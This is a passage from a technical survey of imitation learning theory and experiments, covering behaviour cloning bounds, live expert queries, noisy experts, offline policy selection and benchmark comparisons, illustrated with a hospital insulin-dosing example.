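Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example when the learner is flying a helicopter. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse handing control to the expert. They measure cost over the whole episode, including any harm that results from the state in which the learner hands over.

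When experts act at random, a single disagreement is not informative enough, so the learner adds up the squared Hellinger distances between the base policy and each validator. For action probabilities p and q, this distance is 1 − Σ√(p(a)q(a)). If one policy raises the infusion in 50 per cent of cases and the other in 60 per cent, and both otherwise hold it, the distance is 0.005 per step. With a threshold of 0.2, the learner would stop at step 40. To keep both the stopping rate and the additional cost below ε, the known method may need on the order of 1/ε⁵ demonstrations. Goel and colleagues prove that at least about 1/ε³ are necessary in the worst case.

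They tried this version on a simulated moon lander that had learned without wind and then had to land in wind. In 20 trials with 30 trajectories of each kind and a threshold of 2, it seldom handed over control in calm conditions and did so reliably in wind. But the theorem's upper bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories is at least three times the threshold. Here that makes the bound at least 6, and the distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the threshold that worked in the test.

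## 2024 to 2026: when the number of demonstrations grows with the length of the task

The H² bound for behaviour cloning applies to experts whose rule may change at every step of an episode. For a fixed rule in a finite MDP, counting the missing states gave a loss that grows only in proportion to H. In 2024 Foster and colleagues showed that this slower growth holds for any set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own, whether tables or neural networks. They also proved that live access to the expert cannot improve on it in general. Later papers dropped some of their assumptions, and in one case the number of demonstrations needed then grows exponentially with episode length.

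### Counting episodes that contain a mistake

Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from the learner's average error rate over all steps, which leaves open how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a cloned policy would depart from the clinicians' choice at 1 per cent of the steps in their episodes:

| Distribution of the mistakes | Episodes with at least one mistake | Largest possible loss per episode |
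|---|---|---|
| 50 mistakes in each affected episode | 1% | 0.5 |
| One mistake in each affected episode | 50% | 25 |

In an episode without a mistake, the learner behaves exactly like the expert and loses nothing. The loss is therefore at most H times the share of episodes that contain a mistake. The H² bound must cover the case in the second row because it depends only on the average.

It also assumes that longer trajectories do not reduce the error rate. This can be true, for example, if each patient stays in one state throughout, so that 50 records of the patient contain no more information than one. But then the mistakes fall into the same few episodes, as in the first row. For a set of policies of fixed size, the two worst cases cannot occur together.

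Foster and colleagues therefore bound the share of affected episodes directly. Let Π be the set of policies from which the learner chooses, |Π| their number, and R the largest possible total reward in an episode. For deterministic policies, the proof is short:

1. Let p be the share of the expert's episodes in which a given policy would choose a different action at least once.
2. This policy agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn).
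3. The probability that any policy with p above ln(|Π|/δ)/n agrees with all the demonstrations is therefore at most δ.
4. The learner picks a policy that agrees with all of them. At least one exists, because Π contains the expert's policy.
5. Until its first departure, the learner goes through the same states as the expert with the same probabilities. The share of its own episodes with a departure is therefore also p, and its loss is at most Rp.

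With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss per episode is thus at most R ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

In the insulin example, R is 50. There are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and the logarithm of that number is 139. Keeping the loss to at most 1 therefore takes about 7,000 trajectories. If the rule may change at each of the 50 steps, there are 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ policies. The logarithm is then 50 times larger, and so is the number of trajectories, at about 350,000. The second factor of H in the older bound therefore comes from the size of the policy class, not from cloning itself.

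Ignoring constants, the older formula SH²/n gave 250,000 trajectories. The new figure is larger by a factor of ln 4 because the argument counts policies rather than missing states. Counting missing states is still better in a small finite MDP, where it requires only about 2,200 trajectories, constants included, for an average loss of 1 under a fixed rule. But the new argument also works when nobody can list the states. Foster and colleagues obtain a loss of order Rd/n, up to logarithmic factors, for policies that choose actions by a weighted sum of d known features with the same weights at every step.

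If only the outcome of the episode counts, for instance a reward of 1 for a patient who recovers, then R = 1 and the bound does not depend on the episode's length. Length also does not affect the bound on relative loss. Keeping the loss within 2 per cent of the largest possible reward takes about 7,000 trajectories whether an episode has 50 steps or 500, provided the same set of policies still contains the expert's.

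### Logarithmic loss and experts who vary

Training seldom produces a policy that agrees with every demonstration, and many experts do not always choose the same action in the same state. Foster and colleagues therefore study cloning with logarithmic loss, which is common in practice and is how language models learn to predict the next word. Each recorded action carries a penalty of ln(1/π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the probability the learner's policy gives that action. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Minimising the sum of the penalties selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest joint probability.

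The sum of the penalties over a trajectory measures how well the policy fits the whole trajectory. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories is then at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most 8R times that squared distance. This bound requires eight times as many trajectories as the simple proof, or about 57,000 instead of 7,000.

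In return, the guarantee still holds when training is imperfect. If training by counting mistakes leaves an avoidable error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, up to 5 per cent of episodes can contain a mistake, and the loss can reach 2.5. With logarithmic loss, the remaining training error is already measured over whole trajectories, so it enters the bound without an additional factor of H.

For a stochastic expert, the bound on the loss is of order

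√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. It is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared change in expected remaining reward when the expert picks an action. σ² is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds R².

When σ² is at its maximum of 2,500, the first term requires about 350,000 trajectories for a loss of 1 with a set of 4¹⁰⁰ policies, ignoring constants. Halving the permitted loss quadruples that number. If no single choice changes the expected remaining reward by more than 2, σ² is at most 2² × 50 = 200, and the first term is at most about 28,000 trajectories. The second term is then larger, at about 78,000.

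The slow 1/√n rate is unavoidable. Suppose the clinicians choose at random between two treatments on admission, and the total reward is 50 after one and 0 after the other. In 10,000 demonstrations, the recorded share of each treatment is typically off by half a percentage point, which shifts the average reward per episode by 0.25. Asking the clinicians live would only produce more random answers. Foster and colleagues prove that for every method, with or without live queries, there is an environment with three states in which the loss is at least of order √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. The faster rate that Rajaraman and colleagues found holds only on average over datasets, so the two results are consistent.

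### Where live queries help a learner with clean data

A similar limit applies to deterministic experts. No method can guarantee a loss below order H/n, even if there are only two candidate policies, the learner may query the expert live, and a wrong action reduces the total reward by no more than 1. The reason is the same as in Rajaraman and colleagues' example for known dynamics, where each episode stays in its starting state. If one patient in n has a rare condition throughout the episode, and the two policies differ only in how they treat it, n episodes may include no such patient. The learner then cannot ask the expert about the condition and must guess how to treat it.

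This rules out an improvement for all sets of policies at once, but live queries can still help with particular ones. Let u again be the largest loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. For a version of DAgger with logarithmic loss, Foster and colleagues obtain a loss of order u/n times the sum, over all steps, of the logarithm of the number of rules possible at that step. In the insulin example with u = 2, this gives a loss of 1 after about 14,000 episodes, whether the rule is fixed or changes at every step. Live queries therefore reduce the data needed for a changing rule by a factor of 25. For a fixed rule, the bound is twice as large as the one for cloning, so it shows no benefit.

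A learner can also gain from deliberate exploration. In another example, the environment has an extra state that the expert never visits, where the expert's answer would reveal which of the two policies it follows. A learner that enters this state and queries the expert can soon identify the right policy, while cloning and DAgger still lose on the order of H/n. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. This kind of exploration is of little use where exploring is dangerous, because the learner must enter states that the expert avoids.

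Their experiments are consistent with the main result. They cloned a simulated walking robot and a program that plays the Atari game Beamrider, using episodes of 50 to 500 steps and rescaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every length. The loss hardly depended on the length, and in Beamrider it fell as episodes got longer. In a third task, where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the loss grew with the length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

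### When no candidate policy matches the expert

All these bounds assume that Π contains the expert's policy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe two common ways this assumption fails. A human demonstrator may see things that the robot's sensors miss, and a small language model may be unable to represent everything a larger teacher does. They cite Rohatgi and others (2025), who offer such mismatches as a reason live methods often do better in practice than the theory predicts.

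Suppose the clinicians distinguish 20 glucose bands but the learner's records distinguish only 10, so that even the best available policy errs at 1 per cent of the steps. Cloning can then lose as much as the εH² bound allows, 25 per episode, however many demonstrations there are. Foster and colleagues note that this dependence is tight in general, so the part of the error that more data cannot remove is again multiplied by H². DAgger's bound of 1 for u = 2 still applies if some policy errs at only 1 per cent of the steps in the states that policy itself reaches.

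Foster and colleagues also give a bound for logarithmic loss without the additional factor of H, but it uses a stricter measure of mismatch, the chi-squared divergence between the trajectories of the expert and those of the best available policy. This divergence is infinite if the policy rules out anything the expert does, so it is infinite for a deterministic policy that makes even one mistake on the expert's path. For a policy that takes the expert's action with probability 0.999 at each of 50 steps, the divergence is 0.999⁻⁵⁰ − 1, or 0.051. Multiplied by R = 50, this is 2.6. The bound based on the error rate gives 50 × 50 × 0.001 = 2.5, so the two bounds are about the same in this example because the divergence itself grows with the episode length.

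Live queries can also let the learner avoid representing a complicated decision. Suppose clinicians' choice of first dose depends randomly on many details, but a simple rule at the next step can correct any first dose. A learner that queries the clinicians after its own first doses only has to learn the correction. In a two-step example of this type, Foster and colleagues show that the number of episodes DAgger needs does not depend on how complicated the first decision is, while an offline learner restricted to the candidate policies Π needs a number proportional to ln|Π|.

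### Actions on a continuous scale

If the infusion rate can take any value, a deterministic cloned policy almost never reproduces the clinicians' rate exactly. Every episode then contains a departure, so p is 1. The bound Rp is then just R, the most the learner can lose, and the important question becomes whether small departures stay small.

Let x be the deviation of a patient's glucose from its target and a the adjustment of the infusion, in suitable units. Suppose deviations grow by a fifth per step unless someone corrects them, so that the next deviation is 1.2x + a. The clinicians choose a = −0.3x, which shrinks each deviation to 0.9x. If their records show only patients who are exactly on target, they contain nothing but a = 0 at x = 0. A policy that never corrects anything fits these data as well as the clinicians' own rule. Now let both policies miss the right adjustment by 0.001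 at every step:

| Learned policy | Deviation after 50 steps | Deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects as the clinicians do | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Never corrects | 45 | 410,000 |

A real patient's glucose has limits, but a deviation that grows exponentially reaches any limit quickly. To keep the second policy's deviation below a given level, its error per step would have to be about 9,000 times smaller for every 50 steps added to the episode.

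The same problem can occur in a process that is stable by itself. Suppose the next deviation is 0.9x + a and the clinicians rightly do nothing. A learner that responds with a = 0.3x also fits the records of patients on target, where x = 0, but its response makes any deviation grow by a fifth per step.

More records of the same kind would not help in either case, because they would still lack information about states near the expert's path. One remedy is to record demonstrations in which something goes slightly wrong. Sriraman and colleagues describe a method called DART, which adds noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the data include recoveries. The learner still works from a fixed dataset, but collecting it requires someone to give slightly wrong doses on purpose.

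The experimental evidence is mixed. In Foster and colleagues' experiment with a walking robot, which has continuous actions, the loss did not grow with the length of the episode. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 64 demonstrations of the same task, and it reached 58 per cent of the expert's reward. On a simulated humanoid, behaviour cloning reached 6 per cent, while their own method, which also uses interaction with the simulator, reached 99 per cent. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of continuous actions. Foster and colleagues list stability conditions from control theory as a subject for further work.

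### When some of the expert's actions are slips

Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The goal is for the learner to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

Slips are harmless if they don't change which states appear in the data. With η = 0.1 and noise spread equally over the four actions, the intended action makes up 92.5 per cent of the actions recorded in each state, so the most frequent action is soon clear. But when a slip leads away from the intended path, only demonstrations without an earlier slip show what to do late in the episode. With η = 0.1, only 0.5 per cent of episodes contain no slip in 50 steps.

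For a deterministic expert and known noise, the number of demonstrations sufficient for cloning rises by a factor of order (1 + η)/(1 − η)^(H+2). Sriraman and colleagues also prove that the number needed by any offline method grows exponentially with H in the worst case. The growth becomes noticeable once η exceeds about 1/H, or 2 per cent in the insulin example.

With live access, the learner can go to the later states itself and ask there. One slip in the expert's answer then spoils only that answer and not the rest of the episode. Their algorithm for deterministic experts, NAILGUN, works roughly as follows:

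1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Run an episode, choosing in each state the action with the largest total weight behind it.
3. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every state of the episode.
4. Shift weight towards the policies that explain the answers best, and return to step 2.

The algorithm does not need to know how the noise works, as long as the noise does not favour one action so strongly, or occur so often, that it could pass for the expert's intention. With noise spread equally over four actions and a fixed rule, the numbers of episodes for a loss of 1, without constants, are:

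| Slips per step | Demonstrations without a slip | Recorded demonstrations needed | Live episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 100,000 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.8 million | 9,100 |
| 20% | 0.001% | 910 million | 12,000 |

The figures for recorded data refer to a guarantee with high probability, and those for live episodes to an average.

A more general algorithm, NAIL, also handles stochastic experts if the learner knows the noise. Its bound grows only polynomially with H but starts much larger. At 10 per cent noise, the bound is about a billion episodes in the insulin example. NAIL's bound is lower than the bound for recorded data from a deterministic expert only when episodes last longer than about 140 steps.

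Sriraman and colleagues developed this theory to explain a result from language models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model assesses each token (a word or part of a word). This often works better than behaviour cloning, which trains the student on text written by the teacher. In their first test, small models had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate results. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. If the calculation takes one token per number, about one demonstration in a thousand is entirely correct. Cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million interactions. The two versions of NAIL, in which the student always writes its most probable next token, reached perfect accuracy. With an error-free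 teacher, cloning learned fastest.

The second test used school mathematics problems, with a model of 1 billion parameters teaching one of 270 million. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, made it noisy and reduced its accuracy from 60 per cent to zero. Only one version of NAIL still learned anything from the noisy teacher. With the ordinary teacher, all the live methods did clearly better than cloning. The smaller model probably cannot represent the teacher's policy, so this test combines noise with the mismatch described earlier.

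A student model that writes a wrong answer during training harms nobody, but in the 9,100 live episodes of the insulin example, an unfinished policy treats patients and its mistakes could harm them.

### Learning what actions are worth

A learner may not need to copy the expert's choices in detail. Clinicians may choose between two equally good treatments for reasons that no model could predict, and a learner that can identify both as equally good can choose either. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, therefore replace the set of candidate policies with a set of candidate value functions. A value function gives the expected total reward from taking an action now and following the expert afterwards. The set must contain the expert's true value function, but the learner is given no reward data.

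Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy for one step of the episode at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far up to step h, and ask the expert what to do in the state reached. Repeat this many times.
2. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's answers look most superior to the learner's current choices.
3. Raise the probability of the actions that this function values highly.
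4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same answers, average the resulting policies, and go on to step h + 1.

The number of queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy, but it grows as H⁵R⁴/ε⁴. In the insulin example, this comes to 10¹⁶ queries for a loss of 1, even with only two candidate value functions. A variant reduces this to about a billion. Cloning has by far the better guarantee when the learner can represent the expert's policy, as it can in this example.

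Viano and colleagues also prove that live queries are necessary if the only guarantee is that one of the learner's candidate value functions is correct. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the clinicians can earn the full reward of 1 after either of two first actions. They always take the first, so the demonstrations never show what to do after the second. The correct next step there is to raise the infusion in one version of the environment and to hold it in the other. The two first actions have equal value, so a learner that derives its policy from the values alone takes the second action half the time, and then chooses the wrong next step half the time. It loses 0.25 on average, however many demonstrations it has.

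Cloning avoids the unfamiliar branch by copying the first action. But if there are X starting states, and a different action leads to the familiar branch in each, the learner has to see nearly every starting state. Viano and colleagues prove that in such families of environments, any offline method needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations to reach a loss of ε, even with only two candidate value functions. For 100 starting states and a loss of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 demonstrations. A learner with live access can find out which value function is right with a single query on the unfamiliar branch. Viano and colleagues also show that an offline method can succeed if the expert's own episodes cover enough of the states, but they do not consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

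They tested a simplified version of OVI, with one policy for all steps, in four simulated control tasks. The expert's network was 64 neurons wide, and the learners' networks were between 2 and 64 neurons wide. Cloning and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI kept a good score even at the smallest width.

OVI reaches the expert's reward without behaving like the expert. In a synthetic environment, its loss fell quickly while the total variation distance between its trajectories and the expert's stayed the same. A learner of this kind therefore lacks the protection that a small distance offers against dangerous events the reward function fails to penalise.

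### Practising without asking the expert

Another group of methods practises in the environment but never queries the expert. One of these, MB-AIL by Li and colleagues, receives a fixed set of demonstrations and repeats three steps. It looks for the reward function under which the demonstrations most outperform its own practice episodes, fits models of the environment to those episodes, and plans with the plausible model that predicts the highest reward. This last step, the opposite of pessimism, leads the learner to try actions whose outcomes are still uncertain.

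Their bounds are "second-order", meaning that they shrink as the variance of the total reward falls. With all rewards divided by 50, so that the total is at most 1, the number of demonstrations is of order σ_E² ln M/ε² + ln M/ε. Here M is the number of candidate reward functions, and σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any of them. In the insulin example, if each of the 400 state-action pairs may have a reward of 0 or 1, the second term alone requires 14,000 demonstrations for a loss of 2 per cent, twice as many as cloning. If there are only ten candidate reward functions, and the expert's total varies with a standard deviation of at most 0.1, about 170 demonstrations are enough, but the learner must then also practise for at least about 2,500 episodes.

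Cloning has another advantage when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. The number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε, because it only has to match the expert's actions. For MB-AIL the number grows as 1/ε², because it has to match how often the expert reaches each state, which depends on chance.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all methods, including purely offline learning, which is the case with no practice episodes. In their hardest environments, any learner needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, where σ² is the largest variance of the total reward under any candidate policy and reward function. With σ² = 0.25 and ε = 0.005, this comes to 10,000. The theorem also gives a minimum amount of practice, but this minimum contains the factor e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of demonstrations. That factor is already 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 20 demonstrations, so with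 10,000 the required practice is negligible. Except when the variance is tiny, the theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an offline learner needs more demonstrations than one that practises.

### What refusing live interaction costs

Whether a hospital pays for staying offline depends on which assumption fails. For a loss of 1 in the insulin example, again without constants:

| Situation | Recorded demonstrations | Live queries to the expert |
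|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, fixed rule | 7,000 | No general saving |
| Stochastic expert, fixed rule | Up to 350,000 | No general saving |
| Rule changes at every step, one wrong action costs at most 2 | 350,000 | 14,000 episodes |
| Deterministic expert with 10% slips | Up to 1.8 million | 9,100 episodes |
| Best available policy errs at 1% of steps | A loss of up to 25 can remain | A loss of up to 1 can remain |

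The records alone may not show which row applies. If a cloned policy predicts only 90 per cent of the clinicians' actions in records set aside for testing, the clinicians may vary their treatment or make slips, the policy may be too simple, or there may be too few demonstrations. Live queries would help greatly if slips lead patients into other states, but not if the clinicians vary their treatment on purpose.

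Several clinicians can help narrow this down without treating any patients, by looking at the recorded states and saying what they would do. If they agree with each other but not with the record, the recorded action was probably a slip. If they agree with the record, the fault lies with the policy or the amount of data. If they disagree among themselves, the expert is best modeled as stochastic. This review can correct the actions in the dataset, but it cannot add states that the original clinicians never reached because of earlier slips.

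## 2020 to 2026: experiments, and choosing a policy without running it

The guarantees so far apply to an algorithm whose settings are already fixed. In practice, someone has to choose the learning rate, the length of training and many other settings, and the same records can produce a good policy or a useless one depending on these choices. In a hospital, running every candidate policy to find the best would expose patients to the bad ones.

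Smith and colleagues criticise most earlier work on offline methods for using the true reward to choose settings. They call this a data leak, because the true reward then influences the policy. In the extreme case, one could treat every weight of a neural network as a setting, and a nominally offline method would do all its learning in the real environment. In their own experiments, they tried ten combinations of settings for each algorithm, with six random starting points for each combination. Testing 60 such policies on 30 patients each would take 1,800 patients.

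### Selecting a policy from records alone

The alternative is to estimate from recorded data how well each candidate would perform, which is called off-policy evaluation. Paine and others proposed choosing settings in this way in 2020. But the estimator has settings of its own, and if these are wrong, its estimates can be worthless. Smith and colleagues therefore first tune the estimator on policies of known quality:

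1. Divide the records into a training set and an evaluation set. Divide the evaluation set again, into records for fitting the estimator and a held-out part that supplies starting states for comparing policies.
2. Take at least two deterministic policies of known and different quality. Estimate their values with various estimator settings, and keep the settings whose ranking of these policies is closest to the true one.
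3. Train the imitation algorithm on the training set, using each combination of its own settings and several random starting points.
4. Estimate the value of every trained policy with the tuned estimator. Choose the combination with the highest average estimate.
5. Run only the policies from this combination in the real environment, and report their performance.

Their estimator is a neural network that learns a value Q(s, a) for the policy π being evaluated. For each recorded transition, it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action that π would take in the recorded next state. The data may contain no example of that action in that state, so the network may have to extrapolate. Suppose every reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network always gives the unrecorded pair a value 2 per cent higher than the recorded one. Each full update multiplies the old estimate by 0.99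 × 1.02 = 1.0098 and adds 1, so the estimate grows without limit, although the true value cannot exceed 100.

Smith and colleagues saw this divergence with many estimator settings. For one policy, the estimates were stable when the evaluation data contained similar amounts of expert and supplementary data, and tended to diverge when the mixture was less balanced. The protocol excludes candidates whose estimates diverge. Smith and colleagues consider this an advantage because these policies have probably moved far from the recorded behaviour.

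The tuning in step 2 is a weak test if only two policies are available, because an estimator that ranked them at random would be right half the time. Among settings that rank them correctly, the protocol selects the one whose estimates are closest to the true values, which helps. But the known policies in the experiments were the ones that had produced the data, and their scores differed widely (56 and 111 on one task). Ranking two such policies correctly is much easier than ranking ten candidates of similar quality.

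Choosing the highest estimate also favours candidates whose scores are overestimated. If ten candidates all have a true score of 60 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 75. Averaging over random starting points reduces this effect but does not remove errors shared by all estimates for a candidate. The highest estimate is therefore not a reliable forecast, and the chosen policy's performance can be established only by the final test.

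### What the protocol needs

ILBRL, Smith and colleagues' imitation algorithm, learns without true rewards, but their method for choosing its settings requires an evaluation set whose recorded transitions include them. A hospital that can assign a true reward to every recorded step could also use offline reinforcement learning directly.

The protocol also takes a lot of data. In the experiments, the imitation algorithms trained on 600,000 transitions, about 18,000 of which came from 18 expert trajectories. The estimator used another 500,000 transitions and worked best when half of them came from the expert. Those roughly 250,000 expert transitions are about 14 times as many as the imitation algorithms received. Smith and colleagues found that 100 expert trajectories were enough for behaviour cloning to match the expert on several tasks. On those tasks, someone with the estimator's 250 or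 so expert trajectories could have used behaviour cloning alone.

The protocol could still be useful. For example, the known policies could be an old and a new treatment guideline, each with many scored records, while the hospital wants to imitate an expert whose policy differs from both. The experiments did not test this case.

### Results on four simulated robots

Smith and colleagues used D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots that have to move forward without falling. The supplementary data came from a half-trained policy. They compared ILBRL with cloning, which used only the expert data, and with two methods that also used the supplementary data: SMODICE, which matches visit frequencies, and ORIL, an offline version of adversarial imitation. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to the benchmark's expert. The intervals are the reported 95 per cent intervals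 for three trained policies, each with 30 runs:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILBRL | 65 ± 8 | 50 ± 1 | 81 ± 6 | 105 ± 1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 69 ± 15 | 5 ± 0.3 | 27 ± 6 | 22 ± 5 |
| SMODICE | 53 ± 3 | 43 ± 0.4 | 76 ± 1 | 90 ± 1 |
| ORIL | 6 ± 5 | 55 ± 4 | 25 ± 14 | 36 ± 2 |
| Supplementary policy | 56 | 43 | 67 | 88 |
| Expert, as run by Smith and colleagues | 111 | 94 | 108 | 122 |

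ILBRL has the highest average, 75, compared with 66 for SMODICE and about 31 for both cloning and ORIL. But cloning scored higher than ILBRL on Hopper, though the intervals overlap widely, and ORIL scored higher on HalfCheetah. ILBRL also improved on the policy that supplied most of the data, which would matter to a hospital. That policy averaged 64 and the expert 109, so ILBRL closed about a quarter of the gap.

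When Smith and colleagues pooled the four tasks, ILBRL was the only method that beat the supplementary policy by a statistically significant margin. The evidence for single tasks is weaker, because the confidence intervals use a normal approximation with only three policies. Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating spread from three values, would make the intervals 2.2 times as wide. ILBRL's lead would still be clear on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Hopper or Walker2d.

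How ILBRL compares with cloning depends on the amount of expert data. Smith and colleagues chose 18 trajectories because this was the largest number at which cloning began to do poorly. They found that with the larger amounts of expert data used in earlier work on SMODICE, cloning came close to the best possible performance on some tasks. The results therefore show that supplementary data can help when demonstrations are scarce, but they don't show that ILBRL is generally better than cloning.

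### How the tested algorithm differs from the one in the theorem

ILBRL's guarantee concerns finite MDPs, whereas the robots have continuous states and actions. Smith and colleagues had to replace most of the algorithm:

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Offline learning method | Phased Q-learning | TD3-BC, which uses neural networks |
| Artificial reward | 1 for pairs in the expert data, otherwise 0 | Falls with distance from the nearest expert pair |
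| Expert | Deterministic | Partly random |
| Supplementary data | From a policy that visits every pair | From one half-trained policy |

The smooth reward modifies one that Ciosek used with live practice. If d is a pair's distance to the nearest expert pair and d_max is the largest such distance in the dataset, the reward is 1 − √(d/d_max). It falls steeply at first, so a pair at 1 per cent of the largest distance has a reward of 0.9 and one at 25 per cent has a reward of 0.5.

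TD3-BC looks for a policy whose actions have high estimated values and stay close to the recorded actions. ILBRL multiplies the closeness term by the artificial reward, so that the policy copies the expert more than it copies the supplementary policy. This weighting improved the overall score, though not on every task. The tested algorithm is therefore partly weighted cloning, and its success is little evidence that phased Q-learning would work or that the theorem's bound is realistic.

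### Learning from expert data alone

Jarrett and colleagues proposed energy-based distribution matching (EDM) in 2020. Unlike ILBRL, which needs supplementary data, EDM uses only demonstrations. It is designed to learn from which states the expert visits as well as what the expert does there.

A typical policy network gives every action a score f(s, a) and makes each action's probability proportional to e^f(s, a). Adding the same number to all scores in a state doesn't change these probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, and so do scores of 5 and 3. EDM uses this freedom to model how common each state is, with a frequency proportional to the sum of e^f(s, a) over all actions. In the example, a state with the second pair of scores is modelled as about 20 times as common as a state with the first.

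Training teaches the model to predict the expert's actions, as in cloning. It also raises the modelled frequency of states in the demonstrations and lowers that of states generated by the model itself. The algorithm never needs to run the policy. It generates each state by starting from a random or previously generated one and taking 20 small, noisy steps towards states with a higher modelled frequency.

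Jarrett and colleagues tested EDM on three small control tasks and an Atari game, BeamRider. They trained 50 policies for each method and number of demonstrations and ran each for 300 live episodes. A score of 1 equals the demonstrator and 0 a random policy:

| Task | Cloning, 1 demonstration | EDM, 1 | Cloning, 3 | EDM, 3 | Cloning, 15 | EDM, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
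| CartPole | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LunarLander | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| BeamRider | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the improvement is clear with up to ten demonstrations. On Acrobot and LunarLander, the differences are no larger than about one standard error. The differences are largest on BeamRider, where EDM is ahead at all five dataset sizes, but the standard errors there are so large that no difference reaches two of them.

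Records that show only states can also help EDM. On CartPole, EDM improved when Jarrett and colleagues added such records to a single complete demonstration, but the gain was smaller than from adding two additional complete demonstrations.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, object that the state frequencies EDM models may be unrelated to the states the learned policy would actually visit. Jarrett and colleagues had acknowledged that EDM loses this connection because it cannot run the policy. Swamy and colleagues also point out that EDM, unlike cloning, may fail to recover the expert's policy because the same parameters have to describe both the policy and the states. With a network of limited size, describing the states better might mean predicting the actions worse.

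### The Markov balance method

Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, use a different property of the demonstrations. After the expert takes action a in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ and the next action a′ must satisfy

P(s′, a′ | s, a) = π_E(a′ | s′) × P(s′ | s, a),

where π_E is the expert's policy. Their method, MBIL, first estimates the two probabilities written with P from the demonstrations. It uses normalizing flows, neural networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one by a series of reversible steps. MBIL then trains a policy to satisfy the equation, with an ordinary cloning loss added.

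For discrete actions, they used the same three control tasks as Jarrett and colleagues. MBIL came close to the expert on each task with at most three demonstrations, and on CartPole with one. On simulated robots with continuous actions, where EDM does not apply, MBIL came close to the expert on every task with one demonstration.

In a finite MDP with a deterministic expert, neither method has an advantage over cloning. If EDM has a separate score for every state-action pair, it can fit the state frequencies exactly without changing the action probabilities, so it learns the same policy as cloning in every demonstrated state. For MBIL, estimating both probabilities by counting makes them equal whenever a′ is the expert's action in s′, so the equation holds only if the policy takes that action with probability 1, as the cloned policy does. The gains must come from how neural networks treat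 similar states, which the finite theory does not cover. Agrawal and colleagues prove no bound on the data MBIL needs and name this as a subject for further research.

Their results also raise doubts about how weak cloning is. With one demonstration, cloning by minimising squared error was one of the strongest baselines on the robots. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, cloning had 18 demonstrations and scored only 5 on HalfCheetah. The expert data came from different sources, so the results are not directly comparable, but the learning rate may also explain some of the difference. Smith and colleagues' protocol selected learning rates between 0.005 and 0.017 for cloning, while Jarrett and colleagues used 0.001 with the same optimiser on other tasks. If the offline estimates led to a poor learning rate, some of cloning's low scores come from that choice rather than from a lack of demonstrations.

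MBIL is also sensitive to its settings. On the two-legged Walker2d, it approached the expert's performance when the cloning loss had a weight of 1 and the balance loss a weight of 0.001. Neither loss did as well alone. Agrawal and colleagues ran the policies for ten live episodes after every 500 training steps, and their curves show cloning getting worse on Ant and Walker2d as training continued. Someone with only recorded data would not see this decline and would need another way to decide when to stop training.

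### Later methods and changed environments

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still cites the 2020 results in which EDM outperformed inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial methods on control tasks and medical records. But many newer methods add supplementary data because, as Seo and colleagues explain, expert data are often scarce.

ORIL takes its reward from a discriminator, whose training can be unstable. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) instead bases the reward on distance from the expert's data, as ILBRL does. It uses expert data without actions and measures the distance in the internal representation of a planning model trained on the offline dataset.

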